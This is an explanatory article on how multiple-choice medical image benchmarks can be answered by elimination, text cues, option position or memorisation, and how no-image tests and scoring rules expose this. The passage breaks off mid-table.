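# Answering by Elimination in Multiple-Choice Medical Image Questions, and How to Test for It

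## Medical image questions with answer options, and what elimination means

Medical visual question answering means answering a written question about a medical image, such as a chest radiograph, a slice from a CT scan, a stained tissue slide or a photograph of a rash. Researchers use the task to test whether computer models can read the image, much as medical schools use it to test students. *Medical Visual Question Answering*, a survey of the field by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), dates the first public challenge to 2018 and lists the jobs that people hoped such a system might do, from answering referring doctors' questions to giving a second opinion.

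Many of the tests now in use are multiple-choice. The model receives an image, a question and a short list of possible answers, one of which is right. This format makes marking easy, but it also lets a model answer correctly without reading the image properly, by eliminating the answers that look wrong and choosing whatever remains. A model that perceives little in the image can therefore score high, so anyone who runs such a test or judges a claim based on one needs a way to check whether this happened.

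### The model and the question

The models under test are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of numerical vectors, and a projection layer converts those vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) calls the converted vectors visual tokens. The language model processes these tokens together with the words and writes its answer piece by piece.

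In this arrangement, the answer doesn't have to depend on the visual tokens. The language model has learned a great deal of medicine from text, so it can produce a plausible diagnosis from the question and options alone. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* suggests, as an interpretation, that a model answering directly may rely more on textual expectations and coarse visual cues when the visual evidence is weak.

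A multiple-choice item has a stem, which is the question text with any patient history, and a set of options. The correct option is the one marked in the answer key, and the others are distractors. Scoring is usually mechanical. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), for instance, the model returns a letter that has to match the key exactly. This kind of score doesn't measure how the model reached its answer. Random guessing among k options scores 1/k on average, which is 20% with five options and 25% with four. A solver who correctly rules out even one distractor and guesses among the remaining options will score above chance on average.

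Six sources of questions come up again and again in this research:

- The NEJM Image Challenge is a weekly feature of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Readers see a clinical image, usually with a brief case description, and choose among five diagnoses, as *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes. It had run to 1,021 cases by May 2025. Readers find it hard: across 207 cases in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), the share who answered correctly ran from 28% to 88%.
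- The JAMA Clinical Challenge, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, presents a difficult real case with four options and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) collected 1,524 of these cases.
- VQA-RAD pairs 315 radiology images with 3,515 questions and answers. Clinicians wrote the questions, and some answers are closed (yes or no, for example) while others are open.
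- MedXpertQA-MM, which Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, introduced, has 2,000 five-option questions at the level of licensing and specialist examinations. Many come with patient records and test results, and the average question is about ten times as long as one in VQA-RAD, which leaves far more text to reason from.
- MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images from biological research. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, had biologists write them, at 30 to 40 minutes apiece.
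- ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs.

### One radiograph, four solvers

Take an invented item. The image is a chest radiograph, the stem is "What is the diagnosis?", and the options are these:

A. Fractured collarbone
B. Perforated duodenal ulcer
C. Pneumothorax on the right, with partial collapse of the lung
D. Hiatus hernia
E. Dislocated shoulder

The answer in the key is C. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. All five conditions can show up on a chest X-ray, since the image includes the collarbones, the top of the abdomen and usually the shoulders.

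A radiologist sees a fine white line on the film, inside the ribs on the right, with no lung markings beyond it. The line is the edge of a lung that has come away from the chest wall. The radiologist answers C, pneumothorax, and would have given that diagnosis without the options. This is recognition, which means identifying from the image the finding that decides the answer.

A junior doctor misses the line and works down the list of options instead. The collarbones are unbroken. There is no crescent of gas under the diaphragm, which a perforated ulcer would often cause. There is no pocket of gas and fluid behind the heart, so a hernia looks unlikely, and both arm bones are in their sockets. Only C is left, so the junior doctor chooses it. This is elimination, which means choosing an option because the others have been ruled out, on whatever grounds. The grounds here are good, since the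 junior doctor read four fine details correctly. But the junior doctor didn't see the finding that matters, and couldn't have chosen between C and "normal chest" if that had been one of the distractors.

Coarse visual elimination means ruling out options from gross features of the image, such as the organ shown, without seeing the finding that decides the answer. For example, a student glancing at a screen from the doorway can tell only that the image shows lungs. Of the five options, two are a fracture and a dislocation, two concern the gut, and only C concerns the lungs, so the student picks C. This works only because the wrong options all concern other parts of the body. If pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) replaced the fracture and the dislocation, the student would have to guess among three options.

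Text elimination means ruling out options using the stem, general knowledge or the wording, without using the image. Suppose a colleague on the phone hears the stem and the options but never sees the film. The colleague rules out the fracture and the dislocation because they seem too easy for an exam question, since a doctor can often find either by examining the patient. The ulcer goes too, because an image might show gas that has leaked from the gut but is unlikely to show the ulcer itself. Between the hernia and the pneumothorax, the colleague picks option C because it is the only one of the two that gives a side and an extent. The answer is right, though the reasoning is shaky. The extra detail in option C is an option cue, meaning a feature of the options that points to the correct one.

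All four get the same mark.

Real candidates mix these methods. Holland, McGarvey and colleagues (2024), in *A Qualitative Exploration of Student Cognition*, asked 30 first-year medical students to think aloud while each answered 14 questions on histology, the study of tissue under the microscope. Half of the questions came with an image. In 194 of the 420 responses, the student produced an answer before going through the options. In 151, the student had no answer ready and worked by elimination. One student ruled out a blue dye after seeing nothing blue in the picture, which takes only a glance. Another needed some knowledge of histology to rule out the thyroid because the tissue had no follicles, the small sacs that fill a thyroid.

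A tester has no such direct account from a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handle this in *MedQA-MM* by describing routes, which they define as observable paths from some part of the input to the answer. They make no claim about the model's hidden thinking. The word "elimination" calls for the same caution. Saying that a model answered by text elimination combines a claim about which information was enough for the answer with an inference about how the model used it.

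The evidence for how a model reached its answer is often weaker than the evidence that the answer was correct. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) replaced medical images with black rectangles and found that models still got some questions right. It attributes this to general medical knowledge or option elimination, but a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used, and a few other habits would produce the same answer.

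### Other ways to be right without the finding

A model may have seen the item in training. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Readiness* that many benchmark questions are public on the web, so they can end up in training data unintentionally. A solver who remembers that the answer to this item is "pneumothorax" has not eliminated any options. Zuo and colleagues had language models rephrase their questions, partly to guard against answering from memory.

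A model may also favour options in a particular position. If it tends to choose the third option whatever the question, it will get the invented item right for no medical reason. Shuffling the options exposes this bias, since a solver who eliminates options based on their content should choose the same diagnosis wherever it appears.

Inference from the patient history is harder to classify. Suppose the stem had begun, "A tall, thin man of 22 has sudden pain in the right side of the chest and is short of breath." This is the textbook patient with a pneumothorax, and the colleague on the phone would go straight to C without considering the other options. Gu and colleagues give a similar case, in which a model diagnoses pneumonia because a productive cough and fever often accompany it in the training data. In both cases, the solver reasons from the text to a diagnosis and eliminates nothing.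 But the history can also be used for elimination, since a patient's age or sex may make a distractor absurd. Withholding the image does not distinguish between these two uses, because the history remains available for both.

Using the patient's history is not a fault in itself either, since doctors seldom read a film knowing nothing about the patient. Many NEJM cases supply clinical context, as *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) notes, and about three quarters of them have a vignette of some kind. Wang and colleagues judge each question separately, because age, sex or symptoms may be clinically necessary in one and a shortcut in another. They count these details as a shortcut when they let the solver bypass the ability that the score is supposed to measure. That seems right, but it means that automatically filtering for questions that include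 a history won't identify the bad ones.

### Clinicians rule things out too

Doctors use elimination in diagnosis. They list conditions that could explain what they see, then look for evidence that excludes some of them. *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis* cites observations of physicians discarding hypotheses that conflicted with the facts of the case.

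Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, show how this looks in an examination. They gave written cases to 20 specialists in gastroenterology and 20 final-year students, then asked each to explain how they had reached their diagnoses. On the five-option questions the specialists had weighed the options one by one in only 5 of 80 answers, against 37 of 80 for the students. But in another 36 answers the specialists had followed what the researchers call a scheme, a branching map of possible causes in which each piece of evidence closes off some branches. So the specialists excluded plenty. They excluded causes on a map they carried in their heads, and mostly left the printed list alone. (The explanations came after the answers, so they may be tidier than the thinking was.)

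Strong candidates also work back from the options, so doing this is not a reliable sign of weakness. In *Visualizing cognitive processes in medical education*, Klutmann, Dietzsch and colleagues had 210 fifth-year students write down how they arrived at each answer. The share of reasoning from the answer choices, which they call backward reasoning, ranged from 1.1% on a factual question to 33.3% on a diagnostic one. Stronger students reasoned both backward from the choices and forward from the stem more often than weaker students, who more often showed no coherent clinical reasoning.

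In the exam, exactly one of the five options is guaranteed to be correct, so ruling out four proves the fifth. A junior doctor on a ward has no such guarantee, and after ruling out a fracture, an ulcer, a hernia and a dislocation would still have many other diagnoses to consider.

The mark for option C is therefore a sound measure of how often a solver picks the keyed answer from a given set of five. It is misleading as evidence that the solver can recognise a pneumothorax on a film. A tool that checks a doctor's short list might still work well by elimination alone, provided that it rules options out based on real findings. But a hospital that means to give a model unread films needs one that can recognise findings, like the radiologist in the example, and it cannot learn from a multiple-choice score whether the model does this or only eliminates options, like the student in the doorway.

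### Where the concern came from

Educational researchers have written about test-wiseness in human examinees since the 1950s. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as the capacity to use the features of a test, or of the testing situation, to get a high score (quoted in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*). *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-item tests of skill in using clues such as the length of the correct option or a word shared by the stem and an option. The 39 entering medical students who took them averaged about 65%.

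A related effect is cueing, where seeing the options prompts an answer that the candidate could not have produced unaided. Schuwirth and colleagues wrote about it in 1996, and *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites an advantage of 11 points over open-ended questions. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* presents two views. Sam and colleagues hold that using cues to exclude distractors is an examination skill that does not improve a student's ability to diagnose. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten concluded that the response format changes what a test measures less than people tend to think.

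Some evidence suggests that human candidates gain little by starting from the options. The eye-tracking study *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data* found that looking at the options before the patient information was generally a poor strategy, although candidates who already know the medicine may have less need to start with the options.

The practical response was to write better questions. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. *Haladyna (2002)* is an online copy of the list. The invented item above breaks the guidelines on keeping the options about equal in length, avoiding clues to the right answer and making every distractor plausible.

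Computer scientists studying visual question answering with everyday photographs approached the problem differently. Agrawal and colleagues in 2016 and Goyal and colleagues in 2017 drew attention to language priors, the regularities in questions and answers that let a model do well while making little use of the picture. For example, a model that has learned from text that bananas are yellow can answer a question about the colour of a banana without using the picture. Wang and colleagues argue that multiple-choice questions on medical images have both this weakness and the one examiners identified. Burgess and colleagues encountered both while building MicroVQA. When they had a language model turn their biologists' questions into multiple-choice form, many of the distractors could be ruled out with general biology knowledge or were too vague compared with the correct option to be plausible.

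## How far elimination can raise a score

A model that recognises the deciding finding in only three images out of ten can be expected to score 65% on a five-option test if, on the other items, it rules out three distractors and guesses between the two options left. It gets 30% of the items right by recognition and another 35% by guessing correctly on half of the rest, so the score alone is weak evidence of how often the model recognises the finding.

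### The formula

Suppose each item has k options. The solver recognises the answer on a share r of the items and gets all of those right. On the rest, a share 1 − r, it eliminates m of the k − 1 distractors and picks at random from what remains. That leaves k − m options, one of them correct, so the solver gets 1/(k − m) of these items right on average. Its expected accuracy A is therefore:

A = r + (1 − r)/(k − m)

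A solver that recognises the finding in 30% of five-option questions, and guesses among the remaining options on the rest, scores 0.30 + 0.70/5, or 44%, if it eliminates nothing. If it eliminates two distractors on each unrecognised item, it scores 0.30 + 0.70/3, or 53.3%. If it eliminates three, it scores 0.30 + 0.70/2, or 65%, although it still recognises the finding in only 30% of questions.

Each elimination raises the score more than the one before. The first adds 3.5 points, the second 5.8 and the third 11.7. The fourth adds 35 because it leaves only the correct option, as it did for the junior doctor who missed the pneumothorax. The effect of elimination depends on how many options remain, so on a four-option test such as the JAMA Clinical Challenge, the same solver reaches 65% by eliminating only two.

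Elimination can also make comparisons between models misleading. If a new model scores 65% and its predecessor scored 53%, the gain may come from interpreting the images better, or only from ruling out one more distractor per item.

### Why the correction for guessing fails

Examiners have an old remedy for lucky guesses. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace it to Holzinger in 1924. On a five-option test, a blind guesser gets about one item right for every four wrong, so the examiner takes the number of right answers and subtracts a quarter of the number of wrong ones. For a solver that answers every item, the corrected score works out as:

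(A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

This gives 0% for chance-level performance and 100% for a perfect score. For the solver that eliminates nothing, it correctly turns 44% back into the 30% recognition rate. But when a solver does eliminate options, the result is too high: 53.3% becomes 41.7% and 65% becomes 56.3%, although the recognition rate is still 30%.

On a 100-item test, the solver that eliminates three distractors recognises 30 answers and chooses between two options on the other 70, getting 35 right and 35 wrong. Guessing adds 35 points to its score, but the correction subtracts only a quarter of the number of wrong answers, or 8.75 points.

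Testing specialists have long known about this. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, from the Educational Testing Service, lists the ability to eliminate options among the things that undermine the mathematics of the correction. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. In one of his exercises, a candidate knows none of the answers to 24 five-option items but can rule out two options on each. By guessing among the rest, the candidate can expect to get 8 right and 16 wrong, which leaves 4 points after the correction.

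Frary also points out that when nobody skips an item, the correction only rescales the scores. Benchmarks usually require an answer to every question, so correcting model scores will change the numbers but not the ranking.

A tester who knew m could replace k with k − m in the correction and recover r, but m can't be determined from the score. The last column of this table shows how much the result depends on m.

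| Distractors eliminated per unrecognised item (m) | Score at 30% recognition | That score after correction | Recognition rate behind a score of 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 30% | 56.3% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 41.7% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 56.3% | 30% |

The recognition rate could even be zero. A solver that eliminates all four distractors on 30% of the items and three on the rest, then guesses between the remaining two options, also scores 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 65%. One score can't determine both how often the solver recognizes the answer and how much it eliminates, so a tester needs a second measurement, such as the score on the same questions without their options, before drawing any conclusion about recognition.

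### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that the solver eliminates the same number of distractors on every unrecognised item. Real items vary, and this variation raises the score. If the solver eliminates one distractor on half of these items and three on the other half, the average is still two, but the solver guesses right on 37.5% of them instead of 33.3%, and its total rises from 53.3% to 56.3%. A few items with very weak distractors can therefore raise a score more than the average quality of the set would suggest.

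The formula also treats the final guess as random among the remaining options. An option cue in one of them, such as the extra detail in the pneumothorax option, would make the guess better than chance.

The most doubtful simplification is that the solver never throws out the correct option. Let e be the share of unrecognised items on which it does, and let m now count all the options it discards, right or wrong. The formula becomes:

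A = r + (1 − r)(1 − e)/(k − m)

With 30% recognition and three of five options discarded, a solver that discards the correct option 10% of the time scores 61.5% instead of 65%. An error rate of 20% lowers the score to 58%. At 60% the score is 44%, the same as for blind guessing, because discarding three of five options at random would also lose the correct one 60% of the time. Above that rate, the solver would score higher by guessing blindly. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) proves that, on a single item, a candidate who wrongly believes the correct option to be false always has a lower expected score than one who knows nothing.

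Wrong eliminations also mean that the true recognition rate can be higher than the corrected score. If the solver discards the correct option on every item it doesn't recognise, a score of 65% means it recognised 65% of the items. So on this model, the recognition rate could be anything from zero to the raw score of 65%, provided that recognising the finding always leads to the right answer.

### Nedelsky's borderline student

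Examiners have set pass marks by assuming that weak candidates eliminate some options and then guess. Leo Nedelsky published a method for doing this in 1954, and Cizek (1996) explains it in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*. For each item, judges strike out the options that a student on the border between a D and an F should be able to reject, and assume that the student picks at random among the rest. If they strike out two of five options, the student has a one in three chance of answering correctly, so the item gets a rating of 0.33. The pass mark is the sum of the ratings, so 50 such items give 16.5, which Cizek would round up to 17.

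Each rating is the accuracy formula with r set to zero, because Nedelsky's borderline student recognises no answers and can only eliminate options and guess among the rest.

The method has known weaknesses. No rating can fall between 0.5 and 1, because 0.5 means the student is left with two options and 1 means only one is left. Cizek mentions a suggestion that judges tend to avoid giving a 1, which would help explain why the method often produces lower pass marks than other methods.

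Someone auditing a set of medical image questions could use the procedure to estimate what a solver could score without recognising anything. A doctor would strike out every distractor that the text or a glance at the image rules out, and the average of the ratings would be the estimate. The pneumothorax item would get a rating of 1, since the student in the doorway could reject all four distractors. If pneumonia and pleural effusion replaced the fracture and the dislocation, the rating would drop to 0.33. This seems a more realistic baseline than 20%, though a doctor may be a poor judge of which distractors a model can reject.

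*The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) turns the same idea into a statistical model for candidates of every ability. Each distractor has its own difficulty, and the chance that a candidate spots it as wrong rises with the candidate's ability. The candidate then guesses among the remaining options. Like the basic accuracy formula, the model doesn't allow for candidates who reject the correct option.

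This formula has no term for recognition, yet the expected scores it gives range from chance to 100%. Suppose a solver has an 80% chance of ruling out each of four distractors, independently of the others. Its expected score is 67%. If the chance is 90%, the expected score is 82%. In principle, then, a solver can score high without recognising the answer, as long as the distractors are weak enough.

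### Giving marks for crossing out

The final choice doesn't show which options a candidate eliminated, but candidates can be asked to mark them. Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed this in 1956. Under their elimination scoring, candidates cross out every option they believe is wrong. On a five-option item, they gain a quarter of a mark for each distractor crossed out and lose a full mark for crossing out the correct option.

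Crossing out an option at random gains nothing on average under this rule, because it earns a quarter of a mark four times in five and loses a whole mark one time in five. The best policy is to cross out an option only if its chance of being correct is below 20%. A candidate who can't decide between the last two should leave both, because crossing one out at random loses three-eighths of a mark on average.

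The penalty is essential because without it, random elimination can score higher than ordinary guessing. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* (Xiao, 1991) looks at a version in which crossing out the correct option only reduces the item's score to zero. A candidate who crosses out two of five options at random then expects 1.2 points out of 4, or 30%, compared with 20% from guessing on an ordinary five-option test.

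Human candidates do express doubt when given the chance. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, tried a variant of elimination testing in paediatrics and gynaecology exams with 683 medical students. In each sitting, at least 95% of the students left two or more options open on at least one question. They did so on 15% to 19% of questions on average, most often with two options left. The variant gives three-eighths of a mark for crossing out three distractors, the same as the average score for guessing between the last two options after the correction for guessing, so students could not expect to gain by guessing.

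It is less clear whether the resulting scores are better measurements. In *An investigation of the relationships of test characteristics and personality variables* (1979), 278 trainee teachers took an English test under Coombs's rules, in the ordinary format, and with open-ended answers. The elimination scores were more reliable than the ordinary ones because they reflected less guessing, but they agreed no better, and sometimes worse, with outside measures of ability.

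### What it would show about a model

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, suggest elimination scoring as one way to deter language models from guessing. Elimination scoring would also let a tester directly estimate how many options the model discards and how often the correct one is among them, which ordinary scoring does not show. Bechger and colleagues show that, under their model, an examiner can learn more about a candidate's ability from the options the candidate rejected than from the one the candidate chose.

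Scoring by elimination can also separate models that ordinary accuracy can't. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several scoring schemes on 31 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using text-only questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place on accuracy with 98.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.0%. When the models had to list the wrong options instead, in the version without a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash came first with 98.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 18th with 90.4%. Across all the models, the ranking by elimination had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking by accuracy, compared with 0.93 when the ordinary prompt was only reworded.

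Some of that difference may have little to do with knowledge. On MMLU, a test of college subjects, Llama 3.1 70B answered 75.4% of the questions correctly in the ordinary format but scored 14.2% by elimination. Crossing out two of the four options at random would have earned 33%. When the prompt and the scoring rule included a penalty, the model's score rose to 31.9%. A penalty can only lower the score for the same eliminations, so the model must have responded differently to the two prompts. *Check The Scoreboard* describes the Llama models as reluctant to eliminate, which a tester could easily mistake for a lack of knowledge.

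For the same reason, the options a model crosses out on request may not be the ones it rules out when it simply picks a letter. A partial check is to ask each question both ways and count how often the model crosses out the answer it chose. In *Check The Scoreboard*, smaller models and those without extended reasoning tended to contradict themselves more.

Even a perfectly consistent model's eliminations don't show whether its reasons came from the image or the text. On the pneumothorax item, the radiologist, the junior doctor and the colleague who never saw the film would all cross out the same four options and get full marks. To find out where the reasons came from, a tester has to change what the solver is given.

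## Removing the image

The most direct way to test how far a score depends on the image is a no-image test, in which the model gets only the stem and the options. In such a test, the radiologist and the junior doctor would have to answer the pneumothorax item without seeing the image, like the colleague on the phone.

The tester then compares the no-image score with the full-input score and with chance. A no-image score near chance suggests that the text contains few clues to the answers, while a score well above chance means that the model can answer some of the questions without the image.

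### Running the test

The tester asks every question twice, once with the image and once without, and keeps the prompt, the option order and the model's settings the same. Keeping the settings the same can be difficult. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes caused endless loops. They found no significant difference between the two effort levels on a few datasets, but their comparison still changed the effort level as well as removing the image.

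Some testers replace the image with a blank picture or random noise, which can give a different result from sending no image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. With no image, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of the answers it had got right with the real radiograph. With a patch of noise or a photograph of a cat, it answered no whenever it was asked whether a finding was present, and kept at most 41.3%. A model may treat a blank or noisy picture as one that shows nothing abnormal, and sending no image avoids this.

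Comparing the two runs question by question also helps. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 models on 2,579 image questions from Japanese licensing examinations in 11 health professions. GPT-5 scored 79.7% with the images and 56.8% without. It answered 53.2% of the questions correctly both times, 26.6% only with the image, 3.7% only without it, and the rest neither time.

Removing the images can change many answers while barely changing the total score. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, scored 23.1% with images and 22.8% without, yet 16.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The images may have helped on some questions and misled the model on others, or its answers may vary from one run to the next. A tester can estimate that variation by running the full-input test twice.

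Xun and colleagues instead looked at 185 of their questions in which the options are pictures, so a solver without images can only guess. With the pictures present, the six proprietary models averaged 58.6% on these questions. The eight medical models, including Hulu-Med 4B, averaged 19.8%, while guessing would be expected to score 20.4%. Some of the medical models gave answers in the wrong format, which lowers their average a little, but the result still suggests that they were hardly using the images.

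### Scores on NEJM and JAMA questions

In 2025, Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the no-image test on 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions. They then ran it on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. They chose these questions because the text held no clues, and a typical stem is just "What is the diagnosis?"

| Model | NEJM, full input | NEJM, no image | JAMA, full input | JAMA, no image | 175 image-required items, full input | 175 image-required items, no image |
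|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 86.59% | 82.91% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 84.84% | 74.93% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 84.75% | 82.65% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 80.46% | 78.44% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 69.94% | 68.89% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

When the images were removed, GPT-5's score fell by less than 4 points on JAMA, where the written case usually contains enough information to answer the question, and by 13 points on NEJM. How much a model appears to rely on images in this test therefore depends as much on the questions as on the model.

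The most informative results are from the 175 image-required items. GPT-5 answered 66 of them (38%) correctly without the image, while guessing would get 35 (20%) right on average. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because guessing would score between about 14% and 26% in 19 out of 20 tests. If elimination were the only explanation, the accuracy formula implies that GPT-5 ruled out between two and three of the four distractors on a typical question.

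The answer options for one of these items are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the image, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini chose dermatomyositis, the correct answer. The o3 model chose endocarditis, and GPT-4o asked for a description of the image.

A no-image score is also a better baseline than chance when correcting for guessing. For GPT-5 on the 175 items, the ordinary correction, which uses chance (20%), turns a score of 66.3% into an estimated recognition rate of 57.9%. Using the no-image score of 37.7% instead lowers the estimate to 45.9%. This is still rough, because it assumes that the model answers from text equally well on the items it recognises and on the others. It also counts any help from the image as recognition, even if the image only helped the model rule out a distractor.

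### The share of the score that remains

Asadi and colleagues summarise the test with a "mirage score", which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. They calculated it for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

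The ratio makes the text look more useful than it is, because guessing alone gets some answers right. The VQA-RAD questions in this study were all yes-or-no. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of 62.5%, although it had used nothing from the text. Subtracting the chance score from both scores before dividing solves this, and that model's ratio becomes zero. For GPT-5 on the 175 NEJM items, the plain ratio is 57% and the adjusted ratio is 38%.

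Asadi and colleagues also report that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, on every benchmark. Their question counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. It answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts come from a later step of the study, which may have used a separate run. The claim holds for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these two benchmarks, where they scored 44% to 49% without images and 62% to 66% with them.

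Their most striking result comes from a text-only language model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, released before ReXVQA, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers with the radiographs removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of reading radiographs, since a solver can get a top score from patterns in the text. It is weaker evidence about the multimodal models, which did not have the same training. The radiologists did not have it either, and they would presumably also do better after studying 100,000 past questions.

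### Saying nothing, or telling the model to guess

None of these prompts told the models that the image was missing. Gu and colleagues' prompt still described the task as answering questions "about the provided image". The alternative is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask for a best guess.

Asadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-5.1. When they added to the prompt that the image had been removed and that the model should guess, accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is told to guess.

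That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the added note also asked the model to give a reason for its choice. Models are also sensitive to small changes in wording. In another of their tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM without images when the prompt merely named the benchmark.

Removing the image without telling the model seems the better default, because the image is then the only difference between the two runs. Telling the model to guess will probably lower its score, so a tester shouldn't treat that score as the highest the model could reach from the text alone.

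### What to do with refusals

Some models decline to answer when there is no image, as a doctor would if asked to read a missing film, but automatic marking counts a refusal as a wrong answer. This is why GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 NEJM items, or 6 right answers. If the answers it gave were at least as accurate as random guesses, it refused at least 83% of the questions. Gu and colleagues note that refusing may be more appropriate than answering, even though it lowers the score.

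Refusals also make the image look more important than it is. On the full NEJM set, GPT-4o lost nearly 30 points without the images, about twice as many as any other model in the table. Part of that drop probably comes from questions it declined to attempt, so it may not have relied on the images more than the other models did.

Xun and colleagues measured how much the scoring rule matters. Without images, GPT-5 left the answer blank on 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini on 20.3%, usually with an explanation that the figure was missing. They worked out the benefit of the images in three ways:

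| How refusals count | Benefit of images, GPT-5 | Benefit of images, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Left out of both runs | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Filled in at the accuracy of forced guesses | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

Under the first rule the two models look equally dependent on images. Under the others, GPT-5 gains clearly more from them.

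Xun and colleagues asked the models the refused questions again and told them to guess. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, compared with roughly 20% for chance. The researchers conclude that the models had refused because they couldn't tell which answer was right. That is plausible, but GPT-5.1 did worse in the *Mirage* tests when told to guess, so these figures may slightly understate how well the models could answer from the text.

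A tester should report the number of refusals alongside the score. To estimate how much the text reveals about the answers, the tester can reasonably credit each refusal with the chance score of 1/k, since the model could have guessed. Excluding refused questions is riskier, because the remaining ones tend to be those the model found answerable from the text.

Refusal rates also vary between models and between types of question. Without images, Gemma-4-26B declined every question from Lotfinia and colleagues about whether a finding was present. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which is not a medical test, the larger Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions, while three other models refused none.

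When models answer in their own words, a search for fixed phrases would miss some refusals, so *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge. But in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), two automatic judges overestimated how often models answered as if they had seen a valid image, compared with human labels. Checking a sample of the judge's labels by hand would catch such errors.

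### Withholding the question as well

Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, withheld the stem as well as the image. They took 286 image questions from Poland's certification examinations for medical and dental specialists, and 480 text-only questions from the same examinations for comparison. Every question has five options. Nine models answered the image questions from four combinations of input:

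- the options alone
- the options and the stem
- the options and the image
- the options, the stem and the image

Given only the answer options for the text-only questions, GPT-5.6 scored 42.9%, and every model beat the 20% expected from guessing. Options-only scores were similar on the image questions. Adding either the stem or the image raised them, and the stem usually helped more. The exception was LLaVA-PLLuM, a Polish model that did poorly overall. With the options, stem and image, GPT-5.6 had the best score, 79.0%.

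The stem of one examination question presents a CT scan of a patient's head after an injury and asks which statement about the condition is false. Four options describe an epidural haematoma, which is bleeding between the skull and the outer membrane of the brain. The fifth gives the cause as torn veins beneath that membrane, which produce a different kind of bleed. A solver who knows this can pick the odd one out without the scan, and probably without the stem.

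Pokrywka and colleagues also sorted the image questions by how much the image mattered. They judged that 15 could be answered from the text, 131 needed both text and image, and 140 depended mainly on the image. The table gives the number of correct answers from GPT-5.6 with its reasoning mode on and off, calculated from their percentages.

| Questions | Reasoning | No image | Full input |
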